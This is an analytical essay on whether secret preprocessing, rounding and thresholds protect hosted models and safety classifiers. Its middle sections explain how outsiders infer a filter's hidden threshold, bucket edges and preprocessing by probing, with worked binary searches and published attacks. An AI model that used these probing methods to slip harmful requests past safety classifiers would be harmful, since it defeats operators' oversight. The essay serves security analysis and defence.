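# Does keeping preprocessing and output quantisation secret protect deployed models and safety classifiers?

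## What is kept secret, and what Kerckhoffs's principle asks of a secret

Companies that offer machine-learning models over the internet usually run other software before and after the model. Preprocessing changes each input before the model receives it, for instance by shrinking an image or stripping odd characters from a text. After the model runs, output quantisation often replaces its exact score with a coarser value, such as a rounded number, a grade like "low" or "high", or a yes or no. Safety classifiers, which score requests or answers for harm and trigger a block, a warning or a review, are commonly deployed the same way.

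An operator can publish these rules or keep them secret. Security researchers call relying on such secrecy "security by obscurity", and most have long distrusted it, for reasons that depend on what kind of thing is kept secret. Secrecy takes little effort and seems to offer protection, since an attacker who does not know how a filter works should find it harder to beat.

### One image and one chat request

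In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a web forum pays a moderation service to check its members' pictures. A member uploads a photograph 3,000 pixels wide. The service shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels, which is the preprocessing step, and the model gives the small copy a violence score of 0.8372. The service then rounds the score to the nearest 0.05, which is the quantisation step, and returns 0.85. The forum sees the photograph and the rounded score, while the member sees only whether the photograph appears. The service sees the small copy, the exact score, and the resizing and rounding rules.

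Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household chemicals will clear a blocked drain. The operator's software deletes invisible characters, and a safety classifier scores the cleaned text at 0.62. The operator has set two bucket edges, which are scores at which the treatment changes. Below 0.40, the request passes. From 0.40 up to 0.70, it passes and a copy goes to a human reviewer. The threshold for blocking is 0.70, and the system refuses any request that scores at or above it. The person gets an answer about drains. This is a label-only output, meaning they see the decision but not the score, so they cannot tell a score of 0.62 from one of 0.05. They also do not know that a reviewer will read the exchange.

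The forum, the person at the chatbot and an attacker with an ordinary account all have query access. They can submit inputs and see the released outputs, but they cannot see the model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on planning for an adaptive attacker, who knows or infers the defence and changes method to suit it. They consider stopping an attacker who doesn't know about the defence a bare minimum.

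### Coarseness and secrecy

If the moderation service publishes its rounding rule, the forum knows that 0.85 stands for an exact score between 0.825 and 0.875, but nothing finer. Sending the same photograph again returns the same 0.85. Steps of 0.05 between 0 and 1 allow 21 different answers, so one answer carries at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits of information. A score with four decimal places has 10,001 possible values and can carry up to 13.3 bits. The coarser steps hide the difference of about nine bits from everyone outside the service, including people who have read the rule.

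If the service publishes nothing about its rounding, the forum still receives 0.85 but can't tell what range of scores it represents. The service might round to the nearest 0.05, to the nearest 0.01 (a score between 0.845 and 0.855), or always down to a multiple of 0.05 (a score between 0.85 and 0.90).

The same fixed rule produces every answer, so each new answer can reduce an outsider's doubt about the rule by eliminating candidates. An outsider who starts with 1,000 equally plausible rules lacks about ten bits of information in total, and a single later answer of 0.83 rules out steps of 0.05. Coarseness, by contrast, limits the information in every answer. An attacker can still work around it by altering the input slightly and combining many answers, but this takes more queries whether or not the rule is public.

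The same distinction applies to preprocessing. Shrinking a photograph destroys fine detail, and may destroy a manipulation hidden in it, even if the attacker knows the target size. Keeping the target size secret only makes the attacker guess what the model receives. A successful defence with coarse outputs is therefore not evidence that secrecy helps. To show that it does, an experimenter has to hold the processing fixed and compare attackers who know the rule with attackers who do not.

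### Kerckhoffs, Shannon, and Saltzer and Schroeder

Auguste Kerckhoffs gave the classic warning against secret methods in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which set out six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders would share indefinitely. The second and most famous is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He meant secrecy of the system's material parts, such as tables, codebooks and mechanical devices, and expressly not of the key. He reasoned that the enemy might capture a codebook in any engagement, so an army that depended on codebooks could hardly let anyone below a commander-in-chief use them. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. His third requirement was that correspondents be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will.

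Claude Shannon gave the idea a mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a secrecy system as a family of transformations, one for each possible key, and assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". The enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon gave two answers to the objection that real enemies often do not know the system. First, ignorance of the method can count as part of the key. If an interceptor cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message, the choice among the three is the first piece of the key. Second, the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and it is realistic in the long run because a sender must expect the enemy to work out the system eventually.

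Shannon's first answer fits a secret rounding rule well. The rule is a key, but one chosen from a short list of sensible rules. He added that a system with only one transformation has no secrecy, since the enemy can apply the inverse. Rounding, unlike a cipher, has no inverse, so the output stays coarse even when the rule is fully disclosed. An outsider who knows the rule can recover the interval from 0.825 to 0.875, but not the figure 0.8372.

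Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the principle to computing as "open design" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975); Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the original page. They wrote that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, and not on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is good enough. They also argued that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. That reason has less force for a hosted classifier, whose operator gives users its answers but not its code, although anyone with an account can study those answers.

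These texts all allow for secrets, and the security they describe depends on one, the key. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes the issue as choosing carefully which kind of secret to rely on. Using different keys in different places is easy, and it limits the damage from any one leak. A designer can also calculate how long a random key will resist guessing, but nobody can predict how hard a method will be for an adversary to guess.

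The texts also don't claim that publication makes a system safe. Kerckhoffs required that a system stay secure if captured, and an unpublished system can meet that requirement. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) draws on experience in computer security to defend transparency in AI, but it states that its principles do not require disclosing every detail. It also repeats the security writer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open source code helps only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

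### Two tests for a secret

Carlini and colleagues turn the principle into two tests for anything a model's defender wants to hide. The secret must be easy to replace, so that an efficient procedure can generate another after a leak. It must also be impossible to extract, so that someone who can query the system cannot learn anything about it.

Their example of a bad secret is a single random vector that the defender adds to every output of a neural network. Suppose a three-class classifier would return 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for some input, but the service returns 0.73, 0.15 and 0.12. An attacker who knows the original scores can subtract them from the returned ones to get 0.03, −0.05 and 0.02, and then correct every later answer. This requires the attacker to know the model or have a good copy of it, which they advise defenders to assume. The vector passes the first test because the defender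 could replace it instantly, but fails the second because the attacker can recover it with one query. Carlini and colleagues do not object to randomness that the system draws afresh for each query, provided the distribution is public.

A secret rounding step in the moderation chain does badly on both tests. Only a few step sizes are practical, so there are few replacements. The released values are also all multiples of the step size, which can reveal it.

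A large number of possible settings gives little protection if every output rules some of them out. Nine bucket edges with three decimal places can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10²¹ ways, which is equivalent to a key of some 71 bits. But the released grade changes at each edge, so an attacker can search for the edges one at a time instead of guessing the whole arrangement. The simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, also has many keys (26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶), but Shannon estimated that some 30 letters of intercepted text are enough to settle the solution.

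The threshold is the most awkward of the three. With three decimal places, it has about 1,000 possible values, or ten bits. Every decision to allow or block reveals which side of the threshold an input fell on, so, read literally, the threshold fails the second test with the system's first decision. It is also hard to replace. The operator presumably chose 0.70 to balance missed harm against false alarms. Moving it to 0.55 after a leak would block requests the operator meant to allow, and moving it to 0.85 would allow requests the operator meant to block.

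A random key has no such second function. A 128-bit key can take 2¹²⁸ values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. A computer can generate a new key almost instantly. Whether the key passes the second test depends on the method that uses it. If the key only selected the fixed vector in the example above, an attacker could find the vector by subtraction and would not need the key. Defences with secret keys therefore also need a public method whose outputs do not reveal what the key does.

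Weak secrets have a poor record in this field. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) review a decade of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. They write that many early claims of robustness were too optimistic, largely because the evaluations were faulty and the defences often relied on obscurity. A few techniques broke most of those defences. One replaces a step that blocks the attacker's calculations, such as rounding, with a smooth approximation. An attacker with a copy of the model normally follows its gradient, the direction of change that increases the error fastest. Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so this attack fails, but the inputs that fool the model still exist. Schwinn and colleagues add that these older techniques are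 generally not enough against language models, where adaptive testing takes a good deal of human effort. A chat filter that withstands automated attacks may therefore still fail against a determined person.

### The case for secrecy as an extra layer

Hall and colleagues concede that secrecy may well help a system that doesn't depend on it. If an operator builds in the best available protections and also keeps the design secret, attackers first have to find out how the system works. Hall and colleagues object to obscurity as the main protection, which creates false confidence, and to its tendency to weaken designs over the years.

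Saltzer and Schroeder recorded the opposing view in a footnote, which Levchenko also reproduces. Some people, especially those used to military security, agreed that a mechanism must not depend on ignorance but would still have kept its design secret, because secrecy makes penetration harder and, in particular, raises "the risk of detection". This seems to me the best argument for hiding a filter's settings.

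If the bucket edges are secret, an attacker has to probe for them instead of preparing in private and sending one well-aimed request. Probing leaves a run of near-identical requests from one account in the logs, so the benefit of secrecy depends on somebody reading the logs and acting on them.

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, disputes Kerckhoffs's principle itself. He questions why cryptographers, who long ago stopped assuming that attackers have unlimited computing power, still assume that attackers have unlimited ingenuity and will find any workable attack that exists. He treats security as a game in which neither side knows enough to predict the other. A defender who only builds walls has to cover every route in, while one who watches for intruders needs to recognise just one telltale mark. This supports combining secrecy with monitoring, but it is more a proposal than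 a finding. Pavlovic calls his own model very crude, and the programming technique that would make methods hard to work out was still an aspiration.

Defenders of secrecy can also point to the delay it causes. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries held that a military cipher need only resist for three or four hours, because orders soon go out of date. Kerckhoffs disagreed, replying that some messages matter for longer than a day, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later message in the same key. He was discussing the strength of ciphers, not the secrecy of methods, but his reply applies to both. A rounding rule that takes a week to infer gives protection for a week, and then none until the operator changes it.

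Secrecy may also change who looks for flaws. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who choose between open systems and closed ones that take more effort to examine. Malicious hackers tend to gain more from a flaw than honest ones do, so they are more willing to make the extra effort. Park and Park prove that, given enough hackers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its flaws found first by someone who will exploit them. The proof covers only one of several arguments against obscurity, and it may not hold if examining an open system also takes everyone some effort. It also concerns flaws that an honest finder could report and the operator could fix, which include a preprocessing step that lets harmful text through but not a rounding step.

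The legal scholar Peter Swire contrasts computing with a military base, which nobody expects to reveal its booby traps. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, his 2004 article explains the difference by the number of attempts an attacker gets. Secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well against people who can probe cheaply and repeatedly. CITP replies that the military also has fewer options, since it cannot encrypt a troopship and must hide its route instead. A threshold is similar to the route because the operator needs one and cannot replace it with a random key. But unlike a troopship making a single crossing, a filter may answer the same attacker thousands of times. The value of a secret threshold therefore depends on what a query costs, how many queries the operator allows, and how soon the operator notices someone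 probing.

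## How a hidden rounding rule or threshold is inferred from outputs

A service may give every input a score between 0 and 1 but release only a rounded score, a grade, or a decision to allow or block. How long its rounding rule stays secret depends on how many outputs an outsider needs to infer it. If the rounding is evenly spaced, a handful is usually enough.

### The rounding step

Suppose a service returns scores of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. If it rounds to evenly spaced values, the differences between scores are whole multiples of the step size. The natural guess for the step is therefore the greatest common divisor of those differences, which here is 0.25. Using differences instead of the scores themselves also works when the grid does not start at zero, as with 0.025, 0.075 and 0.125.

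The estimate may be too large, because the true step could be 0.05 and the four values could be five steps apart by chance. If the next answer is 0.45, it differs from 0.35 by 0.10, so the estimate falls to 0.05, the greatest common divisor of 0.25 and 0.10. More answers can lower the estimate but never raise it, and they cannot lower it below the true step.

To see how quickly the estimate settles, write each difference as a number of steps. The estimate is right exactly when these whole numbers share no factor larger than 1. Two random whole numbers are both even a quarter of the time, both multiples of three a ninth of the time, and so on through the primes, so the chance that they share no such factor is 3/4 × 8/9 × 24/25 × …, or about 0.61. For m random whole numbers, the chance is 1/ζ(m), where ζ(m) = 1 + 1/2ᵐ + 1/3ᵐ + … is the Riemann zeta function.

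*On the probability distribution of the gcd and lcm of r-tuples* (2013) gives this result as a waiting time. When drawing random integers, the chance that their greatest common divisor has reached 1 by the mth draw tends to 1/ζ(m) as the range grows. The limit is 61% for two differences, 83% for three, 92% for four and 96% for five. *Diffusion Computation versus Quantum Computation* (2026) uses the same law to recover a hidden period from a few of its multiples.

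The law assumes a great many levels, but it hardly matters that a step of 0.05 allows only 21. An exact count of all cases, with the 21 values equally likely, finds that three answers give the right step 61% of the time and six answers 96% of the time. *The Hidden Subgroup Problem* proves a cruder guarantee for any number of levels, which is that ten whole numbers drawn uniformly from a range starting at zero have no common factor at least 97% of the time.

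These methods need outputs spread across the range. Many classifiers score almost everything near 0 or 1, and an outsider who sees only 0.00 and 1.00 learns almost nothing about the step size, so they first have to find borderline inputs. Rounding for display can also make the greatest common divisor misleading. A step of one seventh, shown to two decimals, produces 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, whose greatest common divisor is 0.01. In that case, it is better to count the distinct values. Eight values spaced roughly evenly from 0 to 1 suggest a step of one seventh.

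Outputs at the ends of the scale help show whether the service rounds to the nearest step or always in one direction, which the step size alone does not reveal. A service that always rounds down almost never returns 1.00, and one that always rounds up almost never returns 0.00, so outputs that include both values suggest rounding to the nearest step.

### Bucket edges and thresholds

When buckets are uneven, an outsider has to find each edge separately because there is no single step size to infer. The outsider first counts the distinct values or grades, since ten grades mean nine edges. Rare grades can take many queries to appear. A grade that applies to 1% of inputs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 random queries. The outsider then locates the edges, and the number of queries needed depends on whether they can choose the score that the service sorts into a bucket.

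Outsiders can infer some hidden thresholds from a service's outputs. If an operator deploys a published safety classifier with a secret threshold, anyone can run their own copy, score thousands of sentences, and pick one with almost any score they like. Suppose the service blocks sentences that score 0.70 or above. The outsider sends a sentence that scores 0.5, and it passes. The service then refuses one at 0.75, passes two at 0.625 and 0.6875, and refuses one at about 0.719. These five answers place the threshold between 0.6875 and 0.719, an interval about 0.03 wide. Each answer halves the interval, so ten narrow it to 1/1,024, or just under 0.001.

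Nine edges, searched for one at a time, need at most about 90 such answers.

Someone who knows the scores but cannot choose them needs far more decisions to locate the threshold than someone who can. They can only note the highest score that passed and the lowest that the service blocked. If n scores fall evenly at random between 0 and 1, each of those two scores is about 1/n from the threshold on average, so the gap between them is about 2/n. Narrowing the gap to 0.001 takes about 2,000 decisions. Narrowing it to 0.0001 takes about 20,000, compared with 14 for someone who can choose the scores.

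### Facebook's audience estimates

Facebook's advertising system provides a well-documented deployed case, in which the hidden quantity was a number of people instead of a score. Advertisers could upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers, and Facebook told them roughly how many of its daily users the list matched. It did not explain how it blurred the figure. In experiments from early 2017, Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues, in *Privacy Risks with Facebook's PII-based Targeting*, set out to infer the rule. ("PII" stands for personally identifying information.)

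Researchers wrote a script that collected more than 58,000 of Facebook's audience-size estimates. None was below 20. Estimates up to 1,000 rose in steps of 10, and the step grew to 100 above 1,000, to 1,000 above 10,000 and to 10,000 above 100,000. This pattern appears only when the values are sorted by size, because the greatest common divisor of the whole set is just 10. Repeating the same query 1,000 times in a row returned the same answer each time, so Facebook was not adding fresh noise.

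The next step was to find the edges, where the rounded estimate changes. An advertiser can raise the true count by adding a person to the list, which is as good as setting the score. A list of 300 North Carolina voters gave an estimate of 30. Adding one record moved it to 40, and the fourteenth added record moved it to 50. With a list right at an edge, an advertiser can test whether Facebook counts a particular person by adding them and checking whether the estimate rises.

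Venkatadri and colleagues used such lists to find out who had visited a web page carrying Facebook's tracking code. They recruited 40 volunteers and sent half of them to the page. The method correctly classified all 20 who had stayed away and 18 of the 20 who had visited. The other two had browser extensions that blocked the tracking code. If Facebook had published its rounding rule, the researchers would not have needed their 58,000 queries, but they would still have carried out the attack the same way, by nudging a list up to an edge.

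### What noise changes

Noise makes individual answers unreliable near an edge, so a binary search can discard the half of the interval that contains the edge. To avoid this, the outsider has to repeat queries and average the results. Noise added after rounding moves outputs off the grid and hides the step size, whereas noise added before rounding only blurs the edges and leaves the step size visible, because every output still falls on the grid.

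By early 2018 Facebook had added noise to its estimates. In *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising*, Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues noticed the change because adding phone numbers to a list could now lower the estimate. A list of 77 numbers gave 70, and the same list with three more numbers gave 50. The estimates were still multiples of ten. Uploading one list 100 times produced the same estimate 99 times, so repeating a query did not help remove the noise. Facebook had evidently tied the noise to the contents of the list.

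The researchers got round this by adding phone numbers too long to be real. A fake number changes the list, and so the noise, without changing how many people the list matches. They combined 50 fake lists in pairs and obtained 1,225 estimates of the same audience's size, each with different noise, in about 20 minutes.

The researchers also inferred the new rule from these samples. For any audience, the estimates fell on two or three neighbouring multiples of ten. If the noise is spread evenly over m consecutive whole numbers, ten of those numbers lead to the middle multiple, which should then appear with frequency 10/m. It appeared about half the time, so m was 20. An extra person should then have shifted the frequencies by 1/20, or 0.05, but the shifts were about 0.1, which suggested that Facebook also rounded the count before adding noise. The researchers confirmed this by adding people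 they knew to be active users, one by one, and the distribution moved only with every second person. Facebook was rounding the true count to steps of two, adding noise, and rounding again to steps of ten.

Secrecy did little to protect Facebook in either round, though the noise raised the number of samples needed to answer each question from a few to 1,225. Facebook then withdrew the estimates after researchers showed that advertisers could use a rounding threshold to infer a person's attributes, according to MarTech's *Facebook will no longer show audience reach estimates for Custom Audiences*. When it brought them back, its fix included more complicated rounding and better detection of misuse, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook is reinstating reach estimates in custom audiences*. Detection seems the sounder measure, because the researchers had already worked out one complicated rounding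 rule.

### The threshold's number stays hidden, and it hardly matters

An outsider who sees only decisions cannot determine the threshold's numerical value or the scale of the scores. Suppose one operator blocks at a score of 0.70, and another runs the same model but squares every score and blocks at 0.49. A request that scores 0.62 with the first operator scores 0.3844 with the second, and passes both. Both services pass every request that the first scores below 0.70 and block the rest, so no number of decisions can distinguish them.

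The same holds for any strictly increasing rescaling g, because s ≥ t exactly when g(s) ≥ g(t). In statistical terms, the threshold's value is not identifiable from decisions alone. The person with a copy of the classifier can find a value only because the copy's scores provide a scale, and that value applies only to that scale.

An attacker has little use for the number. They want a harmful input that the service allows, so they care about the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision changes. The two operators above have exactly the same boundary. Suppose the attacker has one picture that the service blocks and a similar one that it allows. They can blend the first into the second in 1,024 small stages and test the halfway blend, then repeatedly test the midpoint of whichever half still contains a change of decision. After ten queries, they have two neighbouring blends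 that the service treats differently, and they have found them without seeing a score.

### A limit on what secrecy withholds

Hiding a rule can keep only a limited number of bits of information from an outsider. Let θ be whatever the outsider wants to learn, such as the exact scores of a set of photographs. Let Y be the service's outputs for a list of queries fixed in advance, and let R be the rule, chosen independently of θ. On average, the outputs provide I(θ;Y) bits of information about θ to someone who does not know the rule, and I(θ;Y|R) bits to someone who does. The difference is at most the entropy H(R), which measures the initial uncertainty about the rule and is just under ten bits for 1,000 equally likely candidates.

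The derivation counts the information in Y and R together in two ways:

I(θ;Y,R) = I(θ;R) + I(θ;Y|R) = I(θ;Y|R)

I(θ;Y,R) = I(θ;Y) + I(θ;R|Y) ≤ I(θ;Y) + H(R)

In the first line, I(θ;R) is zero because the rule is independent of θ. In the second, learning the rule after seeing the outputs cannot add more information than the rule itself contains. Putting the lines together gives

I(θ;Y) ≥ I(θ;Y|R) − H(R).

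Suppose 100 rounded scores would give 300 bits about the photographs to someone who knew the rule. Someone who knows only that the rule is one of 1,000 possibilities still gets at least 290 bits. With 10,000 scores, not knowing the rule still loses them at most ten bits, because that limit applies to the whole series of scores. By contrast, rounding to steps of 0.05 limits each score to about 4.4 bits.

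The limit places no constraint on a single answer, because 4.4 minus 10 is negative, so secrecy could in principle hide everything that answer would have revealed. This agrees with Swire's point that secrecy works best against a first attempt. Over a long series of answers, the attacker often loses well under ten bits, because the outputs expose the rule. Part of the rule can also stay hidden permanently, as the threshold's numerical value does, without depriving the attacker of anything they wanted.

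However, the number of bits in a secret does not measure the effort needed to find it. Suppose a contrived service returns the same constant for every input except one secret input out of 1,000, for which it releases a long confidential record. Somebody who knows the rule needs one query to get the record, while somebody who doesn't needs about 500 on average, even though the secret contains only about ten bits. The bit calculation leaves out this difference because it holds the queries fixed, and knowing the rule helps by allowing a better choice of query. The gap between information and computing time can be even larger. The product of two huge primes fully determines both of them, yet finding them can be hopelessly slow. To estimate how long a secret will last, an operator therefore has to count queries and computing hours as well as candidate rules.

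### What one bit per example gives away

In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) measured how much an evaluator can do with yes-or-no answers, which carry at most one bit each. In their set-up, the service hides its scores, but the evaluator may pick a threshold for each example and learn whether the score reaches it. They allowed only one query per example, so the evaluator cannot recover a hidden score by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in.

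An evaluator can draw a new threshold for each example, uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A hidden score of 0.3 then reaches the threshold 30% of the time, so the share of examples that reach their thresholds estimates the average score over many examples, but does not reveal any individual score. Plaud and colleagues extend this idea to calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right.

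The researchers tested four open language models with seven to nine billion parameters on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and MMLU, a large collection of exam questions that they recast as true-or-false statements. They set the threshold at which the model's answer flipped by adding a chosen constant to its raw score for one of the two permitted answers. In all 4,000 trial queries, the answer matched the side of the threshold that the hidden probability was on. They then simulated the one-bit answers from stored scores to save computing.

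Calibration errors calculated from full scores ranged from 0.060 to 0.346, and their estimates using a single query per example were typically off by 0.001 to 0.057. The method beat the other single-query methods in six of the eight combinations of model and question set. Both exceptions involved Qwen, whose probabilities cluster so closely around 0 and 1 that even a crude guess does well.

To recalibrate an overconfident model, the evaluator fits one number, a temperature, that makes the model's probabilities less extreme. Using 1,024 questions and one bit per example, the method recovered over 98% of the improvement available with full access to the scores. Reconstructing each score by repeated halving took five or six queries per example to do as well.

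Calibration estimates improve more slowly with one-bit answers than with full scores. Going by the convergence rates that Plaud and colleagues give, cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 316 times as many examples with one-bit answers, compared with about 32 times as many with full scores. Confident mistakes can also make the estimates unstable, so the researchers had to place more of their thresholds near 0 and 1.

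Only the scores were secret in this experiment. The evaluator chose the thresholds and knew every one of them, so the study measures the effect of coarse output, not of a hidden rule. The evaluator could also move the threshold, whereas a typical safety filter has one fixed threshold that users can't change. The study does show that if the threshold moves, even the coarsest possible output can support conclusions about a model as a whole that are nearly as good as those drawn from exact scores.

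### Language models as inferrers of hidden rules

The calculations above assume a person who suspects even rounding, buckets or a threshold, and knows what to try. Language models might be able to do this instead, and several groups have tested how well they infer a rule from inputs and outputs.

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three kinds of hidden system: 100 short programs that transform lists of numbers, 46 artificial languages with rules such as "some As followed by the same number of Bs", and an economic formula whose only output is which of two baskets of goods ranks higher. The formula is the closest of the three to a threshold because its output is a comparison.

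When GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 random examples, its performance stopped improving at about ten, while a statistical program that used Bayes's theorem to weigh candidate rules kept improving. GPT-4o did improve when it started with ten examples and could then choose its own queries for up to 50 rounds. A fresh copy of the model given the same queries and answers did worse, which suggests that part of the benefit came from forming a guess and then testing it.

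In 17 of the 20 failed programs that the researchers examined, GPT-4o gave an overly complicated answer. For example, when a program returned the third item of a list, GPT-4o proposed sorting the list first. In 16 of 20 failures with the economic formula, it didn't use the data properly.

In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of 19 models on 96 hidden functions, including ciphers, circuits and physical systems. Each model had 10 or 20 queries and then had to predict outputs for new inputs. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored above 70% on most of the easy functions and about 40% on most of the hard ones. Three strong models did about equally well whether they saw each answer immediately or saw all the answers only after their last query. They were therefore making little use of earlier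 answers to choose later queries, which is the skill needed to find a threshold in ten queries instead of 2,000.

Both studies used models that are now well behind the best. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a task in which an agent has to probe an unfamiliar machine with internal memory and predict its outputs. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 5, reached the reference score of 100 in every trial, on average by the second attempt, and averaged 92.9 over the first five attempts. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated discovery problems that includes hidden laws and rule induction, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 of the 84 instances in the frontier tier, while the benchmark's reference solver solved 79.

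None of these tests involved a rounding rule on a deployed classifier, which is in most respects an easier target. The Bayesian program in the study by Geng and colleagues always had the true rule among its candidates. Anyone investigating a service's rounding has nearly the same advantage, because there are few sensible rules. A short script can list them and eliminate any that the service's outputs contradict. A language model is more useful for earlier steps, such as finding borderline inputs or noticing that the service has altered an input before scoring it.

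## Hidden processing of inputs

Operators often shrink, crop or compress a picture before a model classifies it. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) compared attackers who knew which step was used with attackers who did not. A single unknown step made attacks up to seven times less effective by the paper's measure. But attackers could usually identify the step with a few hundred queries, and for common steps this removed most of their disadvantage.

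### Changes that vanish before the model

Most preprocessing discards information, so many different inputs become the same model input. Researchers call this property invariance. A service that crops a 256 by 256 pixel picture to its central 224 by 224 pixels ignores the border, which makes up 23% of the picture. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel from each block and drops the others, so when it shrinks a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224, 95% of the pixels have no effect on the result. JPEG compression removes fine detail, and rounding the pixel values merges neighbouring shades.

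Hidden preprocessing can waste the queries of an attacker who sees only labels. Such an attacker typically starts from a picture that the classifier already mislabels and moves it step by step towards the original, looking for the smallest change that still fools the classifier. To choose each step, they submit many slightly altered copies and note which labels change. If the preprocessing removes an alteration, the label cannot change, and the attacker learns nothing about the model from that query.

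The attacker also changes pixels that the model never receives. Researchers usually measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. If an attacker spreads a change evenly over N pixels but the model receives only n of them, the change is √(N/n) times larger than necessary, which is 1.14 times for the crop above and 4.57 times for the resizing. Sitawarin and colleagues give this calculation for cropping, where they measured ratios of 1.08 to 1.16. It fits their nearest-neighbour resizing results just as well, at about 4.5.

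### What ignorance of the step costs

Their main target was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They ran four existing attacks on 1,000 test pictures, with 5,000 queries per picture. They then measured how much each attack had to change a picture on average, with a smaller change meaning a more successful attack.

The "seven times" in the researchers' summary refers to the size of the attack's change to the input, not the number of queries. The average change was 3.7 against the bare model and 28.5 against the same model behind one unknown preprocessing step. That comparison uses the attack's default settings. With the best settings the researchers found, the 28.5 falls to 16.5.

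They then designed attacks for someone who knows the preprocessing step. Against cropping or resizing, the attacker first shrinks the picture to the size the model uses and works on that version, so the service's own step changes nothing. The attacker then calculates the smallest change to the full-size picture that makes it shrink to the same result. Against rounding and JPEG compression, the attacker instead applies the step to their own queries, which favours changes that survive it.

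The table gives the average change needed by one of the strongest attacks, HopSkipJump, when any wrong label counts as success.

| Processing step | Attacker does not know the step | Attacker knows the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
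| Round to 16 shades per colour | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Bilinear resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels, shows the effects of coarseness and secrecy separately. An attacker needs a change of 3.6 when there is no resizing, 6.0 when they know how the resizing is done, and 25.5 when they don't. The operator would keep the increase from 3.6 to 6.0 even after publishing the resizing rule, while the rest comes only from the attacker's ignorance.

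JPEG compression looks worse for the operator because it seems to have made the classifier easier to fool. An attacker who knows about it needs a smaller change to the input than with no compression. This weakness did not show when attackers were unaware of the compression.

Sitawarin and colleagues allowed attackers between 500 and 50,000 queries per picture. Progress levelled off at around 10,000, and attackers who did not know the preprocessing step never caught up with those who knew it. On two other classifiers, knowing the step also reduced the necessary change to the picture, about fourfold on one and twofold on the other. But it made no difference to the best attack on very light JPEG compression (quality 100) when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label.

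Ignorance of the step is therefore a serious handicap, and the value of secrecy depends on how long the ignorance lasts.

### Guess and check

Most common image processing steps are idempotent, meaning that applying a step twice gives the same result as applying it once. Suppose a service rounds pixel values to the nearest 10. It turns 143, 87 and 212 into 140, 90 and 210, and a second rounding changes nothing. An outsider who guesses this rule can round the values first and submit 140, 90 and 210. The model then receives the same input as it did for the original image, so the label must stay the same.

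An outsider who wrongly guesses steps of 16 submits 144, 80 and 208. The service rounds these to 140, 80 and 210. The middle value is now different, so the label might change.

Changing one pixel of an ordinary picture by one shade probably won't change its label. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore start by finding a very sensitive pair of pictures. They take any two pictures with different labels and repeatedly blend them until they differ by one shade out of 255 in a single pixel but still get different labels. This takes about 40 queries. Both pictures are then right at the decision boundary, and almost any disturbance puts them on the same side of it.

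Sitawarin and colleagues explain the idea with idempotence on their conference poster, but the test they ran is slightly different. They submitted pre-images, which are other pictures that the guessed preprocessing step would turn into the same result. If that step rounds to the nearest 10, the values 138, 91 and 207 would work, since they also round to 140, 90 and 210.

Let t be the true preprocessing step, g the outsider's guess and f the model. The outsider picks a picture u′ with g(u′) = g(u). If g = t, then f(t(u′)) = f(t(u)), and the label stays the same. If the guess is wrong, the label will probably change for at least one picture of the pair. Because it might not, the outsider repeats the test with new pre-images. Sitawarin and colleagues accept a guess when the chance of passing by accident is below 1%.

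A wrong guess can also pass if it assumes milder preprocessing than the service applies. For example, if a service keeps the central 224 pixels and an outsider guesses 240, the pre-images differ only in a border that the service discards. Every guess above the true size passes and smaller ones tend to fail, so the outsider can find the size faster with a binary search.

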